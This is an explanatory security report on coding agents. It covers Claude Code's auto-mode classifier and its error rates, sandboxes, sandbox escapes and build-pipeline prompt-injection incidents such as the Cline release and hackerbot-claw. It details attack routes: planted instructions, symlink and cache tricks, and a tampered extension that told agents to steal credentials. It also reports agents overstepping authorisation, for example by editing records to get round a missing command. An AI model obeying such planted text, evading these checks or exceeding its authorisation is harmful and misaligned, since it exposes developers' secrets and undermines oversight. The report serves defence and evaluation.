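Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject most of those plans because they want different work done, rather than for security reasons. But developers can judge a plan and have a reason to read it, so asking them to approve a few plans may get better answers than asking them to approve dozens of commands.

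### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with automated checks. It began as a research preview on one subscription plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. One check uses injection probes to scan the tool outputs that the agent reads. When a probe flags an output, it adds a warning but leaves the suspicious text in the input, so the defense still depends on the model following the warning.

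The other check covers what the agent does, and sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that only read, such as opening or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let almost any code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the developer can review and undo them with version control.
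3. Everything else goes to the approval classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the use of outside services.

In the leap-year project, the agent could open the README, repair the date function and create hello.txt in the project folder without review. If the README instead told the agent to send the developer's access tokens to a website, the classifier would review the attempt. Anthropic's current documentation adds an exception to the second tier, under which edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them.

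The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict on each action and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier reasons through the same information before making a final decision. This saves computation because the model reasons at length only about flagged actions.

In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs. Anthropic left out the explanations because an agent can produce persuasive excuses, such as claiming that the user has already approved the action. It left out the tool outputs because they can contain planted instructions. If a README contains instructions to send the access tokens to a stranger's website, the classifier receives the user's request to fix a date function and the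 agent's attempt to send the tokens, but not the README. That is enough information to detect that the action doesn't match the request.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and tool outputs made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only the tool calls, but it then also blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

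The separation isn't complete, because the classifier now also receives the contents of CLAUDE.md, which a stranger may have written if the user downloaded the project. The separation also makes some actions harder to judge. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it.

After a block, the agent can try another approach, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which limits how many tries an attacker gets. In an unattended run, there is no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run at the limit, but under the November documentation the run continues without the blocked action, so the limit no longer stops further tries in unattended runs.

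### Anthropic's error rates

The March post gives error rates for three sets of actions. The middle set covers overeager actions, in which an agent does more than the user authorised because it is trying to help, not because an attacker has directed it. For instance, it might use a credential it happened to find.

| Actions tested | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
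| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable. Without it, the classifier would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls, compared with about 40 in the finished system. But the second stage also approves some dangerous actions that the first had caught, which raises the miss rates.

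The classifier's 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is imprecise because it is based on nine misses among 52 actions. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any mistakes that nobody noticed.

The interval for the exfiltration attempts is much narrower, at about 4% to 7%. But those attempts are synthetic, so the main uncertainty is how closely they resemble real attacks.

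In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated weak evidence of the user's consent as sufficient. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Giving the classifier more facts worked better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier facts such as whether a repository is public or contains unsaved work. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, catching about half of the attacks it had previously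 missed and missing about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm done in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and because rates among flagged sessions don't show how often harm occurs in each mode overall.

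### Ambiguous requests

An independent test produced a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 administrative tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs and deleting outdated files. They deliberately left many requests vague about which items the user meant. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items it should have left alone. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%.

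Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, whereas Ji's team built a stress test in which permitted and forbidden items sat side by side under nearly identical names. The 81% also includes 51 file edits that auto mode never sends to the classifier. The classifier missed 64 (70%) of the 91 forbidden actions it judged. It also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions it judged, so simply making it stricter would not have solved the problem.

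Auto mode exempts edits to project files from review on the questionable assumption that a developer can restore the files from version control. In this test, some of those files were the working records of jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the records directly, without review.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, an open-source agent. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. Each classifier judged its own agent's actions, so the figures aren't a fair way to rank the products.

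Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of support tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. A classifier can't enforce a restriction that isn't in its input, which explains much of the miss rate.

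This only partly excuses the classifiers, because Anthropic instructs its own to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. One of the March post's examples of what auto mode should block is an agent that is asked to "cancel my job" and picks the closest match by name. Some of Ji's tasks are very similar.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. They submitted the same actions to the classifiers with and without that sentence.

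| Product | Forbidden actions missed, original request | Missed with the scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is rare for a change to a safeguard. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the 384 runs produced a forbidden action, so the classifiers had nothing to catch. However, the sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas a developer writing them by hand would sometimes forget a restriction.

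A stronger reviewing model did not help in the same way. On the original requests, it missed 82 of Codex's 84 forbidden actions, compared with 77 for the usual model, and Qwen Code's result barely changed. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

The study also measured how hiding tool outputs from the classifier affects its accuracy. A command that cancels a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in a list that the agent retrieved earlier. Yang's team ran a reconstruction of Qwen Code's classifier with nine models. Without the tool outputs, the classifiers missed 60% of forbidden cancellations even when the request stated the rules. With them, they missed 4%. The team planted no hostile text in those outputs, so the test doesn't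 show how many attacks hiding them would prevent. A vendor might get most of the improvement in accuracy by passing on only verified facts, such as a job's owner, much as Anthropic did after Apollo's test.

Claude Code's classifier also judged the same actions inconsistently. In three runs on the same 24 forbidden actions, with its usual model and the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An attacker whose first attempt fails may therefore succeed by repeating it unchanged, which would not work against a permission filter.

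### Tests with planted instructions

Neither study of ambiguous requests measures how well a classifier stops a hijacked agent. Yang's team included 732 runs with planted instructions from an older public benchmark, but none led an agent to propose a forbidden action, so there was no successful injection for the classifiers to catch.

Anthropic's main evidence on injection is the Trajectory Labs test, which had 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode.

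Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, reviews fewer actions because most run inside a sandbox and only those that need to leave it go to a second model. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the reviewer received 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route for four and asked the user about the other three. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 99.3% of dangerous actions caused by prompt injection and 90.3% of overeager ones. The injection figure covers code execution and data theft. It falls to 90.2% when deletion and tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the extra misses minor.

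The zero for Claude is less conclusive than it would be if all 720 attempts were independent. Ten runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, so the test is closer to 72 independent trials. If attacks could succeed in 4% of such scenarios, a sample of 72 would still have about a 5% chance (0.96^72) of including none of them. The test therefore can't confidently exclude a true rate of about 4%, even for attacks like these, which Trajectory Labs developed against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt to the newer models or to the classifier.

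The result also provides little evidence about auto mode itself. With permission checks turned off, attacks on the same generation of Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three models faced 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. Nearly all the protection came from the models and their training, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to block.

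Codex's results are more informative about review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Auto-review also keeps the sandbox on, which may account for some of the reduction. OpenAI has since released a newer version that could perform differently.

Anthropic argues that the two layers of auto mode reinforce each other, because an attack has to take over the agent and then produce an action that the classifier approves. If the layers failed independently, their failure rates would multiply. If an attack took over the agent 1% of the time and the classifier missed 5.7% of the resulting actions, the attack would succeed about once in 1,750 attempts. But an attacker who disguises the harmful action as a normal part of the job is more likely to get past both layers, so the real success rate could be much higher.

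In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Rehberger tried three variants five times each, which is too few attempts to estimate the success rate precisely but enough to show that the attack works. If the true rate were 4%, three successes in five attempts would occur less than once in a thousand such tests.

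This is compatible with the Trajectory Labs result. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison accepts a reader's objection that the case isn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The agent's surroundings made its own reasonable steps harmful. A test of planted instructions would miss this kind of attack, however many scenarios it included. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude from doing so.

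Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was by design. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. OpenAI takes the same position on Auto-review, which its red-teamers sometimes misled into approving commands.

### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic's position is reasonable for an optional feature, but auto mode was already the default by then. It became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By late November, it was the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, from version 2.1.283 onward. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should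 not replace review of sensitive operations.

Some of Anthropic's public statements were less cautious than its documentation. Willison reports that Anthropic's Cat Wu told an audience before the August release that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Rehberger's result makes that claim hard to defend, and companies deciding what an agent can access should rely on the documentation's warning instead.

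Auto mode still seems a better default than the prompts it replaced. Many users were approving nearly everything or had turned the checks off, and the classifier stops most of the clearly dangerous commands they would let through. Anthropic wrote in March that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command. It still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production systems.

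Developers can combine the two methods. Auto mode still applies a user's explicit ask rules, so a developer can let the classifier handle routine commands and personally approve the few that could do lasting damage, such as releasing software to customers. Those prompts would be rare enough that the developer might read them. Unattended runs can't work this way because nobody is there to answer. Since version 2.1.302, they start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless it was approved in advance.

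## Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits what a command can reach while it runs, whereas a permission filter or approval classifier must allow or block the command before it starts. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits regardless of what a planted instruction has led the model to try.

In Adversa's attack on Plandex, a build file deleted cloud credentials during an ordinary test run. If the credentials were stored outside the project folder, a sandbox that allowed changes only inside that folder would have blocked the deletion without anyone having to read the build file.

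### What the operating system enforces

A program has to go through the operating system to open a file or contact a server. The harness can start a shell command under restrictions that the operating system applies to each of these requests. According to Anthropic, the restrictions also cover any scripts and programs that the command starts.

Suppose the README in the leap-year project gets the agent to run a script that tries to edit the developer's shell start-up file, which runs whenever a terminal opens. When the script tries to write to the home folder, the operating system blocks it and returns an error, no matter how the README is worded or the command is disguised.

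By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds. Inside the project, it protects files that could start programs or loosen the agent's permissions, such as editor settings and Git hooks. The defaults also let sandboxed commands read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials.

Process limits stop a command from acting through another program. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages one application uses to control another. On Linux, a command could act through a local service using a Unix socket, a connection point between programs on the same machine. Claude Code blocks these sockets on Linux only if the user has installed an optional filter.

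Claude Code gives sandboxed commands no direct route to the internet. They must connect through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty. In manual mode, the user decides whether to add a domain when a command first needs it. In auto mode, the agent names the domains along with the command, the classifier reviews both, and any approval expires when the command finishes.

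Anthropic warns that file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any file it can read. Without file limits, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

### Keeping secrets outside

A hijacked agent can't leak a secret it can't read. Claude Code's sandbox can block access to specified credential files and remove specified environment variables, which often hold access tokens. But it has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so credentials stay readable under the sandbox's default settings.

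The sandbox can also give a command a placeholder instead of a real token. When the command contacts an approved host, the proxy swaps in the real token. The agent can use the token without being able to copy it, though it can still misuse the access the token gives at that host. To make the swap, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which is an experimental feature.

The cloud version of Codex removes secrets before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase with network access and secrets, followed by an agent phase that has no secrets and is offline by default. This is a strong protection against prompt injection, although a malicious package could still steal the secrets during setup without the agent's help.

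### The vendors' defaults

The products differ most in their default behavior. The table gives their defaults for shell commands between May and October 2026.

| Agent | Sandbox | Network access for sandboxed commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | No domains allowed at first |
| Codex | On, with writes limited to the workspace | Off, with approval needed for commands that use it |
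| Cursor | On, with writes limited to the workspace | A list of trusted hosts, with approval needed for others |
| GitHub Copilot | Off until the user turns it on | Allowed |

GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* and the security advice for VS Code describe the Copilot settings. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, the default policy permits common tasks such as installing packages and pushing code to a repository. Copilot's sandbox therefore gives little protection against data theft unless the developer also restricts the network.

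Codex's default is the reason OpenAI's automated reviewer has so few actions to judge. Claude Code's sandbox can similarly let most commands run without a prompt, but developers have to turn it on, and many probably never do. Even when it's turned on, if the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the developer has changed another setting. Claude Code also has no sandbox for native Windows, while Codex does.

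### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules. If a developer blocks sandboxed commands from reading a credentials file, the agent's own file-reading tool may still open it. The sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the web-fetching tool either. MCP servers and hooks also run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* describes the same gap for Copilot's built-in tools. In Claude Code Action, the version for build pipelines, an unsandboxed file-reading tool exposed secrets.

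A sandboxed command can also get past its limits with the help of an unsandboxed tool. According to Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code*, a sandboxed command could create a symbolic link inside the project that pointed outside it. When Claude Code later wrote to that path, its unsandboxed process followed the link. Anthropic had in effect assumed that a link was harmless if the command that created it couldn't write through it. It has since fixed the flaw.

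When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside if the user approves in manual mode or the classifier approves in auto mode. But if the developer has written a rule that allows the command, that rule also approves the retry, without a prompt. Developers can turn these retries off.

They can also run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, which puts its file tools, MCP servers and hooks under the same limits. This is the most direct remedy for the gap, but a container protects only what is outside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs inside a container but without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including Codex's credentials.

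### GhostApproval

*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in July 2026, reports that six coding agents would follow symbolic links in a malicious repository and write to files outside the project. In the worst cases, this gave the attacker lasting access to the developer's machine.

The harnesses had judged a file's location by its name alone. An operating-system sandbox applies its rules to the file's real location, but these writes appear to have come mostly from the agents' own editing tools, where the harness has to check the location itself. As the table shows, asking the user didn't make up for the missing check. The vendors' responses are those Wiz recorded at publication.

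| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name, not its target | Rejected |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged, with no fix reported |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | Fixed in 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name, not its target | Fixed in May 2026 |
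| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged, with no fix reported |

In several tests, the model's reasoning included the fact that the file was really a link to something sensitive, but the harness didn't show this to the user. Wiz recommends that harnesses find a link's real target before asking for approval, warn the user if it is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees. This would add very little work for developers, because few ordinary edits go through links to files outside the project.

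Anthropic told Wiz that the attack was outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to resist. The user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. Wiz has the better argument, because even a careful user could not have learned from the approval prompt which file would change.

Anthropic later told Wiz that a warning about links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz sent its report. That is hard to reconcile with Wiz's listing of a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Both companies agree that current versions warn the user.

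### Two Cursor flaws

A second researcher, Ravia, who leads AI research at the security company Cato Networks, also discovered Cursor's link flaw, CVE-2026-50549. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes it and CVE-2026-50548, another way out of Cursor's sandbox, and gives both a CVSS score of 9.8. In both attacks, an ordinary request leads the agent to read a planted instruction, for example in a web search result or a reply from an MCP server.

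Cursor checked where links led before writing. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* explains that if the check failed to determine the location, the agent fell back to the original path and wrote without approval.

CVE-2026-50548 was a flaw in how Cursor set the sandbox's limits. The sandbox let each command write to its working directory (the folder it ran in), which was normally the project folder. But the model could choose a different working directory, and Cursor allowed writes there without checking it. A planted instruction could therefore change where commands were allowed to write. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026), an attacker could overwrite the program that applies the sandbox, so that later commands ran without one.

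Cursor rejected both reports in February 2026, four days after receiving them, because its threat model did not cover the misuse of MCP servers. Ravia objected that this excluded even standard, harmless servers that pass on an attacker's text. Cursor's security team reopened the reports after Ravia appealed.

Both fixes are in Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April. Wiz dates the link fix to 5 June, when the flaw received its CVE, but according to Ravia's timeline, Cursor confirmed on 1 June that the fix had already shipped with 3.0. Users who put off that update had no public record of either flaw for about two months.

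### Files that trusted programs run later

An agent can stay within its sandbox's restrictions and still cause harm outside it. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) present seven findings by the security company Pillar in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's AI editor. They argue that an agent's reach includes any file it can write that a program outside the sandbox will later trust.

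Four of the seven findings clearly fit this description. In one, Cursor's agent could change the copy of Python inside a project, and Cursor's Python extension later ran that copy outside the sandbox while looking for available versions. In another, the agent could write a hook that Cursor then ran. In a third, Antigravity's agent could write an editor task that the editor later started. In the fourth, the attack got past rules that protected Git's settings by folder name, because Git also accepts other names for that folder.

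The other three are different kinds of failure:

- Antigravity's macOS sandbox was a blocklist, and it had missed some ways of starting programs.
- Codex trusted a Git command whose name suggested that it only displayed information.
- Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI let the agent contact Docker, a service that runs containers and has wide powers over the machine. Docker could then do work that the sandbox would have refused.

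Cursor fixed its three project-file flaws. OpenAI patched the Git flaw in Codex 0.95.0 and paid Pillar a bounty for a high-severity bug. Pillar also lists the Docker flaw as fixed. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit, and Pillar mentions no fix for either. For one, Google said an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing planted instructions. That is a weak reason to downgrade a flaw in a coding agent, because people normally use these agents in repositories that others wrote.

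Protecting more settings files would stop the known attacks but would leave vendors with another blocklist. Cohen and colleagues also recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. This is a better fix because it would cover features nobody has thought to list, but some of the developer's own editor extensions would stop working properly.

### Which flaws vendors accept

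*An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, published by the security firm NCC Group in July 2026, covers Claude Code, Cursor and Codex on a developer's own machine. In it, Plaskett (2026) tries to separate product flaws from risks that vendors leave to users. Plaskett finds that vendors generally expect users to be responsible for the environment an agent runs in, including malicious settings in a folder they chose to trust. Vendors are responsible for protecting files outside the workspace and for making the sandbox and network controls work.

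By this standard, GhostApproval was the vendors' responsibility, since the agents wrote outside the workspace. Anthropic rejected that report but accepted one about a flaw in which a sandboxed command created the link. It seems to have rejected GhostApproval because the user had consented, not because it considered links harmless. Consent is an even weaker argument for Cursor's desktop editor, which by default doesn't ask users whether they trust a folder.

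Plaskett lists six sandbox escapes that vendors have addressed: three in Cursor, two in Claude Code and one in Codex. The paper also lists ten ways around permission prompts, nine of them in Claude Code. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and researchers may have paid it less attention, so these counts don't establish that sandboxes are harder to break than filters. Plaskett also notes that flaws in one agent often turn up in another because vendors make similar design choices.

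Plaskett's tests support limits outside the model. The models often refused actions that looked like malware, but ran a program when it appeared to be part of the project's build process. The paper concludes that the harness should assume the model may attempt something dangerous.

### Why an allowed website can leak data

Allowing a domain doesn't control who receives data through that service. A developer might allow GitHub so that an agent can download code, but anyone can open a GitHub account, and a hijacked agent could upload the developer's files to an attacker's repository. Plaskett found that Cursor's default list of trusted hosts included GitHub and Google's cloud. Both carry content from their users, so an attacker could use them to deliver instructions and receive stolen data. Even downloads can leak information, as they did through the pre-approved website in CVE-2026-54316.

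The proxy can't easily prevent this. By default, Claude Code's proxy can read the name of the requested host but not the encrypted contents, so it can't identify which account a request is for. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might also disguise a request's real destination. A company can install its own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but that proxy still has to distinguish a normal upload from a theft.

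The filter itself can also fail. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, reports two flaws that security researcher Aonan Guan found in Claude Code's network sandbox. One let anything inside the sandbox reach any server on the internet. Anthropic has patched both, one of them without a CVE or public disclosure.

Blocking all network access would close these routes, but the agent couldn't install packages or look up how a library works. Installing packages in advance doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent often finds out that it needs a package only after a test fails.

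By default, Codex's web search returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent can look up documentation without contacting live websites. This reduces exposure to newly planted text and should make it harder to send data out through a web request. However, the indexed pages may be out of date and can still contain planted instructions.

*Running Codex safely* describes the network policy OpenAI uses for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. NVIDIA recommends a similar approach, with narrow lists of allowed destinations to reduce the number of approval prompts. This seems a sensible balance for most companies, though someone has to maintain the lists.

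### A working day under strict limits

In its March 2026 post on auto mode, Anthropic called sandboxing safe but high-maintenance. Suppose the developer with the leap-year bug spends a day on an established project, using Claude Code on a Mac. The sandbox is on, it blocks every domain not on its list, and commands can't retry outside it. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice indicates what would go wrong.

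| Task | Result | Workaround | What the workaround costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get colleagues' changes with Git over SSH, an encrypted login method | Fails | Connect over HTTPS | The developer must supply another credential, such as an access token |
| Fix the date function | Works | None needed | Nothing |
| Run the tests with Jest, a JavaScript test program | May hang | Turn off an incompatible helper program | No loss of protection |
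| Install a date library | Fails | Allow the package registry's domain | Sandboxed commands can contact the registry |
| Start a test database in Docker | Fails | Run selected Docker commands outside the sandbox | Those commands have the developer's full access |
| Query the database | Usually fails | Run one script outside the sandbox | The agent may be able to edit the script |
| Test the program against a local web server | Fails | Allow local connections | Commands can reach every other local service too |
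| Log in to a cloud service through the browser | Fails | Allow Apple Events | Commands can start programs outside the sandbox |

A coding agent's main tasks, reading and editing code and running tests, work with little trouble in a sandbox. Most failures involve a network or another program, and several workarounds give the agent access that an attacker would want.

Docker is the hardest case because a broad exception covers everything Docker can do, and even a narrow one may let it act on a project file that the agent has just edited. The developer can require approval each time such a command runs. This brings back a few prompts, but they are for actions that deserve attention.

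Much of this work happens once per project, although a new tool or service can require another exception. Trying out a stranger's repository takes much less work, because the developer mainly needs to read the code, install its packages and run its tests. Strict limits permit nearly all of that once the developer has allowed the package registry, and they are most useful when the repository is unfamiliar.

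## Agents in build pipelines: from a public issue to stolen credentials

A developer using a coding agent at a desk decides when it starts and can refuse its actions. In a build pipeline, a stranger can often start the agent, and nobody is there to refuse its actions. GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, runs a job on a temporary machine whenever a chosen event happens in a repository. A workflow file sets the event, the steps and the job's permissions. On a public project, the event can be a new issue, which anyone with a free GitHub account can open.

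Suppose the leap-year project has become popular, and its maintainers use an agent to sort incoming bug reports. A stranger files a report about time zones that ends with an instruction meant for the agent. GitHub then runs the agent, which reads the report. The stranger doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a project or open a file, and can file another report if the attempt fails.

GitHub deletes the temporary machine after the job, so the secrets on it matter much more than damage to the machine itself. The job needs an API key for the model, and usually a token that lets it label issues or reply to them. Other jobs in the same repository may hold tokens for publishing the software. Anyone who steals a publishing token can send their own code to everyone who installs the next version.

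Getting the secrets out can also be easy, because on a public project anyone can read the agent's comments and often the job's logs. Older pipelines ran fixed steps that a maintainer had written. In a June 2026 report, Microsoft argued that when an agent chooses the steps instead, its prompt and tool permissions become part of the project's security.

By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs triggered by a pull request from a fork, which is someone else's copy of the project. But a workflow can opt out of this, and the default doesn't cover jobs triggered by an issue.

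### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. In December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues using Claude Code Action, Anthropic's version of Claude Code for GitHub Actions. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

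The maintainers had limited the sorting job's permissions on GitHub so that it could read the code and write to issues, but not change the code or publish anything. These limits didn't separate it from the jobs that released Cline, although the maintainers had in effect assumed they did. Jobs in one repository can share a cache, which stores files so that the jobs don't have to download the same packages every time. An attacker who could run code in the sorting job could tamper with cached files that the nightly release job would later load, and the nightly job held publishing tokens.

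The security researcher Adnan Khan found this route, described in *Clinejection*, and tested its first step in a copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction in every attempt. Khan also found that the tokens for nightly test versions could publish normal releases, because the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher or package, not to a type of release.

| Date | Event |
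|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, then tries three more times to reach the company |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests cache tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its tokens |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and Khan warns Cline |
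| 11 February | Cline replies that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes an unauthorised version, 2.3.0, of Cline's command-line tool |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, then withdraws the bad one and revokes the right token |

Cline had deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. It then checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't display the exposed one.

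Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in that it installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without users' consent. According to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, the security company StepSecurity put the number of downloads at about 4,000. The editor extensions, which have far more users, were safe because Cline had replaced their tokens correctly. The harm was small mainly because the attacker chose to add something harmless, when they could have used the same token to deliver malware to the same people.

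The token theft and the unauthorised release are certain, and the thief probably got in by prompt injection. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route but couldn't confirm that the attacker used it. The failed jobs showed traces of a cache-tampering tool that Khan had released earlier, and they began nine days before Khan published the flaw. By then the private report had gone unanswered for a month, so Cline's delay probably helped the attacker more than the publication did. Khan also notes that Aikido Security had already publicly described the same misconfiguration.

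Cline removed the issue-sorting agent instead of trying to make it better at resisting injections. It also stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. The release job now authenticates to npm each time it publishes, so there is no permanent token to steal. An attacker whose code ran inside the release job could presumably still publish during that run, which is why the cache change also matters. Builds take a few minutes longer, and the maintainers have to sort issues themselves.

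### HackerBot-Claw

Four days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began looking for weak workflows in public repositories. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) warned maintainers on 1 March that the account was running code in other people's pipelines and stealing credentials.

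Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, describes attacks on seven repositories. The attacks on six of them exploited workflow mistakes that are much older than coding agents, and didn't involve prompt injection. The workflows either ran code from a stranger's pull request with the project's own permissions, or pasted a stranger's text, such as a file name, into a shell command.

Sharma's count of successful attacks varies from four to six. Job logs and the owners' accounts show that the attacker's code ran in four of the repositories. It probably also ran in a fifth, at Microsoft, where a log has an unexplained delay. At RustPython, a shell began to run the attacker's command, but an encoding mistake stopped it.

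The worst damage was to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that many companies run in their pipelines. The attacker stole a powerful access token, made the repository private, and deleted years of releases. They also published a tampered Trivy extension for code editors. According to Pillar Security, the extension started any coding agents it found on a developer's machine, with their permission limits relaxed, and told them to collect credentials and send them out.

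An attacker tried prompt injection twice, and Claude refused both times. At a project called ambient-code, an agent reviewed pull requests from anyone, and its workflow loaded CLAUDE.md from the submitter's version of the project. The attacker rewrote that file to make the agent vandalise the README, commit the change and post a false approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the attack and warned the maintainers. It did the same when a second pull request presented the instructions as the project's review policy.

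The workflow also limited the agent to a few commands, none of which could change files or commit code. Those limits would have stopped the vandalism even if Claude had obeyed. But the agent could post comments, so probably only the model's refusal prevented the false approval.

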